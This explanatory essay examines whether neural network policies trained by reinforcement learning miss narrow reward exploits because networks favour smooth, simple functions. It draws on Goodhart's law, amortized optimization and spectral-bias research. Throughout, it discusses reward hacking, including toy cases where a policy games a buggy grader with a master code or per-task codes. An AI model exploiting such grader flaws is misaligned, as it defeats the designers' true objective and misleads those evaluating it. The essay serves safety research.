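# Do neural network policies miss narrow, high-reward exploits because networks prefer smooth and simple functions?

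## What is the claim, and what does it mean for an optimum to be sharp?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then changes the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The function that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, is called the *policy*. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), and the training procedure is some form of gradient descent. It repeatedly estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the reward, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that should increase it.

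Designers can rarely measure what they want. A company that wants a helpful chatbot cannot measure helpfulness directly, so it trains the chatbot on a score it can compute, such as a second network's prediction of how people will rate an answer. The *true reward* is what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the score used in its place during training. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without the intended result.

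Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses school grades as its example. Grades track understanding fairly well until students come under pressure to get good ones. Then some students learn for the test and some cheat, and grades can rise while understanding stays the same. In a conference paper with the same title as the post, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a more specific form of the law for reinforcement learning, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers performance on the true objective.

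Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, two of which matter here. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. In their basic model, someone selects only states of the world whose proxy value M exceeds a threshold c, then examines the effect on the goal G.

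In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and high noise, so G falls predictably short of M. If the goal and the noise are independent, centred on zero and equally variable, a state with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is mild, because selecting for a higher proxy value still raises the expected goal value. A proxy value of 8, for example, comes with an expected goal value of 4.

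The *extremal* variant is more serious. States with extreme proxy values may differ in kind from the ordinary states in which people observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a simple curve fitted to data because the higher-order terms look negligible in the observed range. Suppose the goal is x − 0.01x³ and observers have only seen x between −1 and 1. The proxy M = x is then off by at most one percent. At x = 10 the goal is zero, and at x = 20 it is −60 while the proxy is 20. The paper also describes changes of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. In two further variants, causal and adversarial, someone's intervention breaks the relationship.

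Goodhart arguments about AI risk rely mostly on the extremal variant, in which a powerful optimizer drives the proxy to values that nobody saw when they chose it. Behaviour that scores extremely well there may be worthless or dangerous. One reply is that trained neural networks are poorly suited to reaching those values. Networks tend to learn broad, gently varying patterns early and to fit narrow exceptions late or never, so a policy trained on a flawed reward would learn ordinary competent behaviour and miss the strange behaviour that scores best.

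### Direct and amortized optimization

The reply depends on a distinction between direct and amortised optimization. Beren Millidge took it from the literature on Bayesian inference and set it out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay he wrote for the AI safety company Conjecture.

*Direct optimization* searches for the best action at the time of acting. A chess program, for example, expands the tree of possible moves and replies, scores the outcomes and plays the best move it found. If R(s, a) is the proxy reward for action a in situation s, a direct optimizer computes the action that maximizes R(s, a) afresh for each s. In chess, this requires only the rules and a lot of computation. *Amortized optimization* does the work beforehand. A network trains on many situations, which for chess means millions of games, and learns a function from situation to answer, so it can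 produce a move for a new position in one pass without any search. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

In reinforcement learning, amortized methods such as policy gradients use the reward only to update a network, while planning methods optimize directly. Many strong systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program, was built around a tree search but used networks to suggest moves and judge positions. A reader's comment on the essay pointed out that the same reward model can be used either way with a language model. Training the language model against the reward model is amortized, and a single answer then reflects that training. Drawing many answers from a model without that training and keeping the one that scores highest is direct, because the optimization happens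 when the question is asked.

Millidge thinks amortized agents are probably much safer than direct optimizers, because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, while an amortized policy can go only as far as its network generalizes. He doubts that networks generalize well far outside their training data. He also thinks extra computation lets a direct optimizer search more deeply for the maximum, but makes an amortized policy fit the distribution of solutions in its training data more closely. If that distribution gives little weight to dangerous behaviour, a better fit should make the system safer. He expects the returns to extra computation to diminish predictably for amortized policies, with few sudden jumps in ability.

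This argument is weakest for reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its own training data. Another reader of the essay argued that more computation in reinforcement learning mostly means more experience, and that unless something keeps exploration away from the unwanted solutions, they will turn up in that experience and the policy will learn them. The safety of an amortized policy then depends on what exploration happens to find during training, so it is less assured than it would be with a fixed dataset of vetted solutions.

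Millidge adds a tentative caveat. For some problems, the best way to get from a situation to a good answer is to search for one, so training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network. Anyone who mistook such a network for a plain amortized policy would overestimate its safety. He thought the architecture of current networks made this hard within a single pass, since a pass has a fixed number of steps and no natural way to branch and backtrack. One reader thought he was too confident about what a search procedure needs, while another agreed that it plausibly needs some kind of repeated computation. Millidge was more open to search across many passes, in which a language model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, and he already counted step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimization. Models that reason at length before they answer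 have since become common, so this part of the caveat matters more now.

The price of answering without search is the *amortization gap*: the reward lost because one shared network answers all situations, compared with optimizing each situation separately. For a policy π that picks action π(s) in situation s, the gap is the average over situations of

max over a of R(s, a) − R(s, π(s)).

Suppose the best action is 0 in one situation and 10 in another, the penalty is the squared distance from the best action, and the network is too inflexible to respond differently to the two situations. Its best option is to choose 5 in both, which leaves a gap of 25. The definition uses only the proxy reward, so the gap doesn't show whether the lost reward would have come from exploits or from honest skill. The reply to Goodhart arguments works only if much of it would have come from exploits.

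Millidge's distinction also doesn't by itself imply that policies miss *narrow* optima in particular. An amortized policy falls short of the maximum somewhere, but to predict where, we need to know more about the functions that networks learn.

### The question of 2019 and the river

The idea that gradient descent might miss the strangest optima goes back at least to February 2019, when Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the taxonomy above, asked on an online forum for alignment researchers, "How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart?" According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, he had been thinking of optimization as drawing N points and choosing the one with the highest value, with a larger N for a more powerful optimizer. Gradient descent instead starts at one point and climbs. Garrabrant wanted to know whether a high proxy value reached by climbing indicates the same true value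 as one found by luck. He proposed comparing the true values of points with equal proxy values, some found by random sampling and some by local search.

Garrabrant himself suspected the opposite of this claim. He imagined an AI system that designs rockets and compared two procedures. In the first, the system optimizes designs for written specifications, and people look through the results until they see one they approve of. In the second, it also optimizes the designs against an accurate model of human approval. The second procedure worried him more, because approval might be a good guide to value among sampled designs but a bad one among designs that local search had tuned to win approval. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, added to his worry.

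One answer argued the opposite, that local search should tend to find a working rocket rather than one whose shape spells out a persuasive message to the experimenter. Water running downhill from a random point in the United States is far more likely to end at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, because far more land drains into the river. This happens even though Death Valley lies below sea level and is therefore the better minimum. Random sampling, by contrast, would hit equal areas of either equally often. Working rockets, the answer argued, are probably surrounded by a broad range of almost-working designs that lead up to them, while small changes to the other rocket would ruin its message.

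According to the answer, which method does better depends on the landscape, a qualification that later versions of the claim tend to omit. Another reply described a landscape with the opposite result. If the proxy's error consists of many narrow spikes on broad bases, gradient descent will routinely climb them, while random sampling will rarely land on a tip. Whether gradient descent reaches a tip depends mostly on how much of the surrounding ground slopes towards it, and little on the tip's width. Two participants ran a small version of Garrabrant's test, and the sign of their result depended on how they trained the proxy.

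The other half of the claim came from a contributor to the same discussion, who observed that learning-theory proofs of successful network training tend to assume a smooth target function or a clear margin between the classes. The contributor tentatively concluded that the functions networks learn form a smoother and weaker class than the functions they can represent. Combined with the river comparison, this gives the claim that a policy drains towards ordinary behaviour because ordinary behaviour is smooth.

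The rocket search changes the design, so it depends on the slopes between designs, whereas training a policy changes a network's weights and so depends on the slopes between networks. A behaviour may therefore be easy to reach by adjusting weights even if similar behaviours earn much less reward.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim runs as follows.

1. The exploits that Goodhart arguments fear are sharp optima of the proxy reward.
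2. Neural networks under gradient descent fit sharp things last.
3. Training stops before it has fitted them.
4. Therefore trained policies miss the feared exploits.

The conclusion follows only if "sharp" keeps one meaning throughout, and the word has at least four in this debate.

An exploit is *sharp over states* if the best action changes abruptly between similar situations. That is, two situations s and s′ are close together, but the actions that earn the top reward in them are far apart. This sharpness is a property of a function from situations to actions, so seeing it requires at least two situations.

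An optimum is *narrow over actions* if, in a given situation, only a small region of the available actions earns the high reward. For example, only one of a million codes opens a combination lock.

*Sharp over parameters* describes the trained network. An exploit sits on a sharp peak in the space of weights if slightly perturbing the weights of a policy that performs it removes most of the reward.

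Finally, an exploit is *rare under the policy* if the current policy seldom produces it, so its reward seldom appears in training. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by the policy during training. If the policy produces the exploit with probability p per rollout, the chance that it never appears in N rollouts is (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and a hundred thousand rollouts, that chance is about 90 percent. Rarity depends on the current policy, so it can change during training.

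These properties often occur together, which is perhaps why one word has served for all of them. They don't have to.

### Two toy exploits

Imagine an automatic grader that marks answers to ten thousand numbered tasks. Honest work earns at most 0.8. The policy also attaches a six-digit code to each answer. Because of a bug, the grader awards 1.0 whenever the code is correct, whatever the answer says.

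Suppose first that there is a master code, 493027, which works on every task. This exploit is as narrow over actions as the lock, since only one code in a million earns the reward. But the policy that uses it outputs the same six digits whatever the task, so it is a constant function of the state, which is the slowest-varying kind of function. A network can represent it using only the bias terms of its last layer. If networks fit slowly varying functions first, the master code should be among the first things a network could fit once training has come across it.

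Now suppose that every task has its own code, which a scrambling rule computes from the task number. Task 1041 needs 770318 and task 1042 needs 025964. Within any single task, one code in a million still works. But the best action now changes abruptly between neighbouring tasks, so the exploit is sharp over states. A network that cannot learn the scrambling rule has to memorize a table of codes. Each code takes about 20 bits to specify, so ten thousand tasks take about 200,000 bits, compared with 20 for the master code. Knowing the code for task 1041 doesn't help with task 1042. A policy that guesses evenly among codes needs a million attempts on average to find the master code, and ten billion to find all ten thousand separate codes.

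Sharpness over parameters depends on how the network expresses its action, which is independent of the grader. Suppose that for each of the six positions the network gives every digit a score, which it converts to a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If training has pushed the right digit's score 10 units above its rivals' in every position, the policy outputs the master code more than 99 percent of the time. It still does so after a disturbance that removes a whole unit of that lead, so the peak in weight space is flat. Suppose instead that the network outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and that the grader accepts only a window one millionth wide. Then a shift of one hundred-thousandth in one constant term loses the whole reward. This peak is extremely sharp in weight space, even though the exploit is just as constant over states and just as narrow over actions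 as in the first design.

Rarity is also distinct from narrowness. A policy that begins by picking codes at random will almost never hit 493027, but a language model that has read a leaked copy of the grader's source code may write it on the first attempt. Conversely, an action can belong to a large, high-reward region and still be rare because earlier training has made other actions much more likely.

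Even sharpness over states depends on how the states are described. If the grader printed each task's six-digit code at the end of the task, the correct code would still change abruptly from one task number to the next, but a network that can copy text could apply the short rule "copy the last six digits" to every task. The correct code would then be a regular function of the text the network reads, despite being a jagged function of the task number.

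### Which premise needs which property

The premise that networks fit sharp features last is about functions from inputs to outputs. A policy's inputs are states, so the premise applies only to exploits that are *sharp over states*. This includes the exploit with separate codes but not the one with a master code, however hard the master code is to guess.

The premise that training stops too early could refer to two different delays. The first is the time a network takes to fit a jagged function when it already has the right answers to learn from, and here too the relevant property is sharpness over states. The second is the time before the policy first produces the exploit, which depends on how rare the exploit is, and on narrowness over actions only to the extent that it makes the exploit rare. This second delay may be long, but it has little to do with neural networks. A lookup table with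 a separate entry for every state has no tendency towards smoothness, and it would also fail to learn from a reward it never received. An argument from rarity can therefore be sound without supporting the idea that policies miss exploits *because* networks favour smooth and simple functions.

The third property, sharpness over parameters, describes how abruptly the reward changes as the network's weights change. The shape of the reward as a function of the weights affects whether gradient descent reaches a peak and whether it stays there despite finite steps and noisy estimates. This would be a separate reason for policies to miss an exploit. It needs separate evidence because the two versions of the master code show that neither of the first two properties determines sharpness over parameters.

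The claim also assumes that the feared exploits are sharp. Goodhart arguments concern extreme and unusual behaviour, which suggests that the exploits are narrow over actions and perhaps rare. These arguments give no particular reason to expect the best exploit to change abruptly from one situation to the next. Some extremal failures aren't narrow at all. In the example with the cubic term, the proxy is a straight line with no peak, so an optimizer that keeps increasing it moves steadily past the best point, at x of about 5.8, and into disaster. For the claim to hold in its original form, the exploits worth fearing would have to resemble the table of ten thousand codes more than the master code or the straight line. Even then, a policy that missed them might not avoid the harm.

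## Why do networks fit smooth functions first, and how much later do they fit the rest?

Most of the evidence that networks fit sharp functions late comes from supervised learning, where the training data include the right answer for every input. It is therefore about how long a network takes to fit an exploit already in its data, not how long a policy takes to find one.

### The sine-wave experiments

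Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles between 0 and 1, the next 10, and so on up to 50. They used a network with six layers of 256 units and trained it on 200 evenly spaced points on the curve. During training, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The slow waves appeared first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest.

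A wave's *frequency* is its number of cycles per unit of input. Almost any function is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a function that changes abruptly needs high ones, so the result matters for more than sine waves. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit a function's low frequencies before its high ones, which is called *spectral bias*. Xu and colleagues documented the same pattern at about the same time and called it the frequency principle.

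In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues shifted the weights of a trained network in random directions. The fast waves faded from its output much sooner than the slow ones, so the fast waves must depend on finely tuned weights. For targets like these, a function that is sharp over states also tends to be sharp over parameters. But a function can be sharp over parameters without being sharp over states. Even a constant function was sharp over parameters when the grader accepted only a window one millionth wide.

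The group also trained networks to distinguish two handwritten digits after adding wave-shaped noise to the labels. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's performance on the true labels. With high-frequency noise, the error on the true labels first fell and then rose, because the network fitted the real pattern early and the noise later. Stopping training at the low point would give a network that had learned the real pattern and missed most of the noise. People who make the reply to Goodhart arguments hope that networks will miss exploits in the same way.

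### Why fast components take longer

The standard explanation uses the *neural tangent kernel*, an approximation that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, to track how the network's errors change at each training step.

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let e_j = f(x_j) − y_j be its error on training input x_j, where y_j is the right answer. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Let g(x_j) be the gradient of the output at x_j, which lists how much a small change in each weight would move f(x_j). One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights by

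−η Σ_j e_j g(x_j).

This change also moves the outputs for other inputs. To a first approximation, the output at x_i moves by the inner product of g(x_i) with the change in the weights. The error at x_i therefore changes by

−η Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) e_j, where K(x_i, x_j) = g(x_i) · g(x_j).

The kernel K is large for two inputs if changing the same weights pushes both outputs in the same direction, so correcting the network's output at one input also moves its output at the other.

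The approximation is to treat K as fixed throughout training. If e is the list of all the errors, each step replaces e with (I − ηK)e, where I is the identity matrix. The errors then split into components (the eigenvectors of K) that evolve independently. K multiplies component i by a number λ_i, its eigenvalue, so each step multiplies that component by 1 − ηλ_i. After t small steps, the fraction left is

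(1 − ηλ_i)^t ≈ exp(−ηλ_i t).

Shrinking a component to 5 percent of its original size takes about 3/(ηλ_i) steps, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. A component with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long.

High frequencies have small eigenvalues because nearby inputs have similar gradients. A training step that raises the output at one input also raises it at nearby inputs. If the error varies slowly, nearby inputs need the same correction and the effects add up, but if it alternates rapidly, they need opposite corrections, which mostly cancel.

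For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the components are exactly sine and cosine waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) shows that the eigenvalues for a two-layer network shrink as 1/κ² for a wave of frequency κ. A wave with ten times the frequency should therefore take a hundred times as long to fit. In the paper's experiments, the time to reach 5 percent error grew as κ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, in two-layer networks and in deeper ones with five and ten hidden layers.

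In their more dramatic example, a network learned the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slow wave after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but took about 22,000 to fit the whole curve. That is about 440 times as long, while the square law predicts a ratio of only about 12 for these frequencies, so the two times shouldn't be read as a measurement of the law.

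The formula also explains why making the fast waves taller didn't help in the sine-wave experiment. A taller wave starts with a larger error, but the error shrinks by the same fraction at each step.

### Where the approximation fails

K stays nearly fixed only if the weights hardly move during training, which is called lazy training. The theorem that Basri and colleagues used in 2019 guarantees this for networks whose width grows with the seventh power of the number of training points. Their experiments used 1,001 points, and that number to the seventh power alone is about 10²¹, but their two-layer networks had 4,000 units. The square law therefore held in networks far narrower than the proof requires, at least for small networks on simple data. Basri and colleagues left open whether the law matters for large practical systems.

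Ordinary networks also develop new internal features as their weights change, which a fixed kernel can't do. These features change K and can turn a slow component into a fast one. Kernel models perform somewhat worse than ordinary networks, and researchers still debate how much of real training kernel models explain.

The derivation assumes a fixed set of inputs with fixed right answers, so it fits reinforcement learning even less well. A policy's training inputs are the situations it gets into, which change as it learns. The formula is therefore a guide to which functions will be slow to learn, but it can't predict how long a particular policy will take to learn them.

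### Frequency and density together

Real training data are crowded in some regions and thin in others. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, extended the kernel analysis to such data. They concluded that a network learns a pattern of frequency κ at a point x in a time of order

κ^d / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the training data around x. The inputs lie on a sphere, and d is the dimension of the space around it. A circle lies in a plane, so d is 2.

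On the circle, a pattern with ten times the frequency of another, in a region with a hundredth of the data density, takes about 10,000 times as long to learn. The higher frequency multiplies the learning time by 10², and the lower density multiplies it by another 100. If the network learns the ordinary pattern in a thousand steps, it needs about ten million to learn the sharper, rarer one. On a sphere in three dimensions, the factor would be 100,000. For a given dimension, the delay grows as a power of the frequency. It grows exponentially only with the dimension.

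The claim is strongest for an exploit that works only in odd situations, which training seldom includes, and that requires a different action in each. The network then has few examples from which to learn an especially jagged function of the state. The effects of rarity and jaggedness multiply, so the training required can exceed any realistic budget even when neither is extreme.

The proof is much narrower than the formula. It applies to the circle, to a two-layer network with only its first layer trained, and to a density that is constant within each of several regions. It bounds the time for the whole circle by κ² divided by the lowest density anywhere. The group relied on experiments for higher dimensions and deeper networks. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) later proved in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* that the bias persists for more general uneven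 data, again in two-layer networks.

Differences in data density can also reverse the usual order. Basri and colleagues trained a network to fit the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, with plentiful data in one region and sparse data in another. The network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave where data were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave where data were plentiful. For inputs on a circle, a wave with ten times the frequency takes equally long to fit if the data are a hundred times denser. A policy might therefore learn a jagged exploit in common situations before it learns smooth, honest behaviour in rare ones.

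For a policy, p(x) measures how often training includes a *situation*, not how often the policy tries the exploit there. A chatbot may get the same prompt in every batch and never produce the one answer that the grader wrongly rewards. The formula doesn't include this delay, which comes from exploration. In reinforcement learning, p(x) can also change during training. If an exploit leads the policy into more of the situations where it works, p(x) rises for those situations and the delay given by the formula shrinks.

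Taken literally for an image with thousands of pixel values, the exponent in κ^d would rule out learning anything but the most slowly varying patterns, yet image classifiers learn more than that. One reason may be that real data don't fill the space of possible inputs. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface that winds through the input space in a complicated way. A function can alternate rapidly along such a surface and still vary slowly across the space around it, just as a path that zigzags up and down a smooth hillside rises and falls many times although the hillside has a single gentle slope. As with the grader that printed the codes at the end of each task, the difficulty depends on how the input is presented to the network.

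### Image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, looked for the bias in modern image classifiers. Directly measuring the frequencies of a function with thousands of inputs is impractical, so they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and blurred each label by an amount that rose and fell in waves across the space of images. They could then see when a network began to reproduce waves of a given frequency.

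Within the experiment's 250 epochs, the networks fitted sufficiently slow waves almost at once but never fitted sufficiently fast ones. One network did not begin to fit a wave of intermediate frequency until around epoch 150. This supports the premise that ordinary training can end before a network has fitted its sharpest targets. However, larger networks fitted the fast waves more readily, so any protection the bias provides may weaken as networks grow.

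The group also gradually blended one photograph into another and recorded how the network's output changed. Over training, the output became smoother between photographs of the same class and sharper between photographs of different classes. This contrast was greater in more accurate networks. Good classifiers therefore learn abrupt changes where these help fit the labels, and a policy might do the same at the edge of the situations in which an exploit earns a high reward.

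Researchers have since observed the bias across many network structures and loss functions, and also with quasi-Newton methods, which use information about curvature to choose their steps, according to the review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025). *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper, reports that high-frequency errors often remain after the loss has stopped falling noticeably. Stopping training when the loss levels off may therefore leave the high-frequency components unfitted. The paper also notes that the bias is stronger when each unit applies a smooth function to its input, and weaker when that function has a kink, as the common ReLU does.

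### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, the clearest measurements concern *value functions*, which give the total future reward an agent can expect after taking an action in a situation. Many methods train a network to estimate these values, then use the estimates to choose actions or train a policy. If the network smooths over a narrow peak, its estimates contain no signal that would direct the policy toward that peak.

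*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) studies this with a small problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. Each of the two actions has its own zigzag line, with ten random corners, that maps the current state to the next one. The rules are simple, but the correct value function is jagged, because looking one step further ahead applies the zigzags once more. The longer the agent's horizon, the more of the value function is high-frequency.

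A network with four layers of 400 units fitted this function poorly after 400 epochs. A network trained directly on the correct values, rather than partly on its own estimates as in reinforcement learning, did just as badly. Using twelve layers didn't solve the problem either. The original four-layer network fitted the function well after 2,000 epochs, so it was already large enough and only needed more training.

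They addressed this by changing the input. A layer of *Fourier features* replaces the state x with many waves of the form sin(wx + b), whose frequencies w are initially random and then adjusted in training. A function that oscillates rapidly in x can be a simple weighted sum of these waves, so the rest of the network only has to learn a smooth function. With Fourier features, the network fitted the toy problem in 400 epochs.

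The group then tested the change on eight groups of simulated robot-control tasks. It improved results on the more complex tasks and matched the ordinary network on the simpler ones. The modified networks matched the ordinary ones with a quarter as many updates on a walking task, and a sixth as many on a task with a running four-legged robot. On the four-legged task, giving the ordinary network more updates for each new piece of experience made learning collapse. In reinforcement learning, then, it may not be possible to overcome the bias by training for longer.

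These experiments changed both the value network and the policy network, so they don't show how much the policy's own bias mattered. Few experiments measure this bias in policies directly. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) also studies value networks, using polynomial input features that can vary more quickly at higher degrees. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, degree 4 worked well and performance collapsed at degree 8. On the harder Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, degree 8 led to a better policy. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy training targets, because a network that readily fits high frequencies also fits the noise. Designers therefore have a reason to keep some smoothness, although they will give it up where a task rewards precision.

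### The bias limits speed, not capacity

These results don't show that networks are unable to represent sharp functions. Rahaman and colleagues started from the observation, which they credit to Zhang and colleagues (2017) among others, that large networks can fit even random data perfectly. Random labels have no pattern, so the network must in effect memorize each one. In a 2019 experiment, Basri and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with half of the labels randomized. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose steeply, then fell as it memorized the wrong labels.

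The exploit with ten thousand separate codes is a problem of this kind if the network can't learn the scrambling rule. A large enough network given all the codes as training labels could memorize every one, but only late in training.

Changing the weights in the loss can also change the order of learning. In the kernel derivation, multiplying a component's share of the loss by w_i multiplies the rate at which its error shrinks by the same factor, so the error decays as exp(−ηw_iλ_i t). On the circle, eigenvalues fall as 1/κ², so weighting errors by κ² would cancel the bias toward low frequencies. Yu and colleagues showed that a family of loss functions that work this way could amplify, weaken, cancel or reverse the bias. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes the same competition between this bias and a feature's weight in the loss, in networks that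 learn to solve differential equations. The networks learned high-frequency features more slowly at first, but eventually learned them because those features mattered more to the loss.

Weighting the loss therefore has a different effect from making a wave taller in the target. An exploit that earns far more reward than honest work might benefit from something like loss weighting, since many reinforcement-learning updates give more weight to better-rewarded actions. How much it benefits depends on the training method.

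In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined Fourier features with attention, the mechanism transformers use to select relevant information. Their networks learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks with the same Fourier features. Engineers working on images and physical simulations treat spectral bias as a defect and have become fairly good at reducing it. Anyone relying on spectral bias for safety has to assume that developers won't use these methods in policies.

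### Sparse parity

Error on sparse parity doesn't follow the slow, steady decline that the kernel formula suggests for sharp functions. A *parity* function gives whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the answer, so neighbouring inputs can have opposite labels. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, explain that parities act as the waves for functions of bit strings, and the number of bits checked acts as the frequency. In a *sparse* parity problem, only k of the n bits matter, and the learner isn't told which.

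With 3 relevant bits among 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. A nearly correct guess is no better than a random one, because the parity of a set with only two of the three right bits matches the answer exactly half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks solve such problems. The researchers tried 15 configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant ones. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Transformers also succeeded, though less reliably.

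In most cases, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose abruptly. The group traced the eventual success to a faint signal in the gradient, which pushes the weights on relevant bits slightly differently from the rest. This difference builds up while accuracy still looks like chance. The networks weren't searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. For an idealized network, the group proved that the error stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of the time before success. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a network won't learn a sharp function.

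The kernel approximation also fails badly on sparse parity. Barak and colleagues prove that for small networks no fixed kernel can fit all sparse parities, yet small networks learned them by developing the right features. The approximation therefore implies that small networks can't learn these functions, when in fact they learn them slowly. For a parity of k bits in a string of n bits, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, and it grew even faster on longer strings. Parities of many bits soon become unlearnable in practice. A parity of three bits changes abruptly between similar states but has a short description, so a simplicity bias, meaning a preference for short descriptions, need not work against it.

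Later work has examined what shortens this delay. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied sparse parity with a limited dataset. A learner could succeed through a large network, a lot of data, many training steps or luck, and more of one could partly make up for less of another. Wider networks needed less data because they were more likely to start with some units well placed to find the relevant bits. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reproduces the sudden drop in error as data increase, but only when the model includes a way for the network to single out relevant inputs.

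*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds a series of such transitions. Its target function combines many features of decreasing strength, and each becomes learnable only once the amount of data crosses a threshold. If the strength of the i-th feature falls as 1/i, learning ten times as many features takes a hundred times as much data. Below a feature's threshold, even the best possible learner can't learn it. A policy can therefore miss a weak feature for lack of data, regardless of its network's biases.

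Of these studies, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to current language models. The researchers trained transformers on the parity of all 50 bits in a string, about as sharp a function as bit strings allow. A quarter of the training sequences gave the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on up to the answer. The others gave only the final answer. After about ten million sequences of ordinary next-token training, the models' most likely answers were still no better than guesses. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, accuracy rose to 100 percent almost at once.

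The transformers had already learned the long method, in which each step only combines the previous result with one more bit. They used it in a quarter of their sampled answers, and those answers were correct, while their short answers were correct half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, each round doubles the odds of a long answer. The first round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which increases the share of long answers from 25 to 40 percent. The long method becomes the model's most likely response once its share passes about a third. The transformers were large enough to represent the one-step function, but learning it would have taken far too many samples.

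Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this set-up, training succeeds unless the share of worked examples shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the examples' rarity. If one answer in a million used the long method at first, about twenty doublings would make the method common, but the model would need around a million attempts to produce the first such answer.

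## Does a preference for simple functions work against exploits or for them?

Spectral bias favours functions that vary slowly. Trained networks also tend to settle on functions with short descriptions when several fit the data, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. The reply to Goodhart arguments draws on both tendencies, but an exploit can have a short description as easily as the intended behaviour can.

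### Short descriptions and slow variation

The usual measure of a function's simplicity is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No general method can calculate this length, so researchers approximate it, often by compressing a list of the function's outputs and measuring the size of the result.

A function can be simple without being smooth. For example, a function could add up a list of whole numbers, divide the sum by 4 and output yes if the remainder is 0 or 1. This rule fits in one line, yet adding 2 to any number on the list reverses the answer. A function can also be smooth but complex, such as one that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by its own arbitrary weight and adds up the results. Its output changes at a constant rate in every direction, but at 10 bits per weight, describing it takes 100,000 bits.

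Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, trained networks on remainder rules of this kind, with divisors of 10, 7 and 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate faster but barely changes the length of the rule. Networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, learned only the version with divisor 10. They could fit every training example for the other two but failed on new ones. A short description therefore doesn't make a function easy for a network to learn if the function is jagged in the network's inputs.

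Such cases are exceptions, though. When the group measured the functions that untrained networks compute, those with low frequencies also tended to compress well.

### Why random weights mostly give simple functions

One explanation for simplicity bias is that more settings of a network's weights produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. This explanation doesn't depend on gradient descent. If the constant term in the last layer is large enough, the network produces the same output for every input, whatever most of its other weights are. A complicated function needs many weights to take particular values together. Randomly chosen weights would therefore produce the constant function far more often.

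In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen even in ten billion draws if all functions were equally likely. The common functions all had low complexity.

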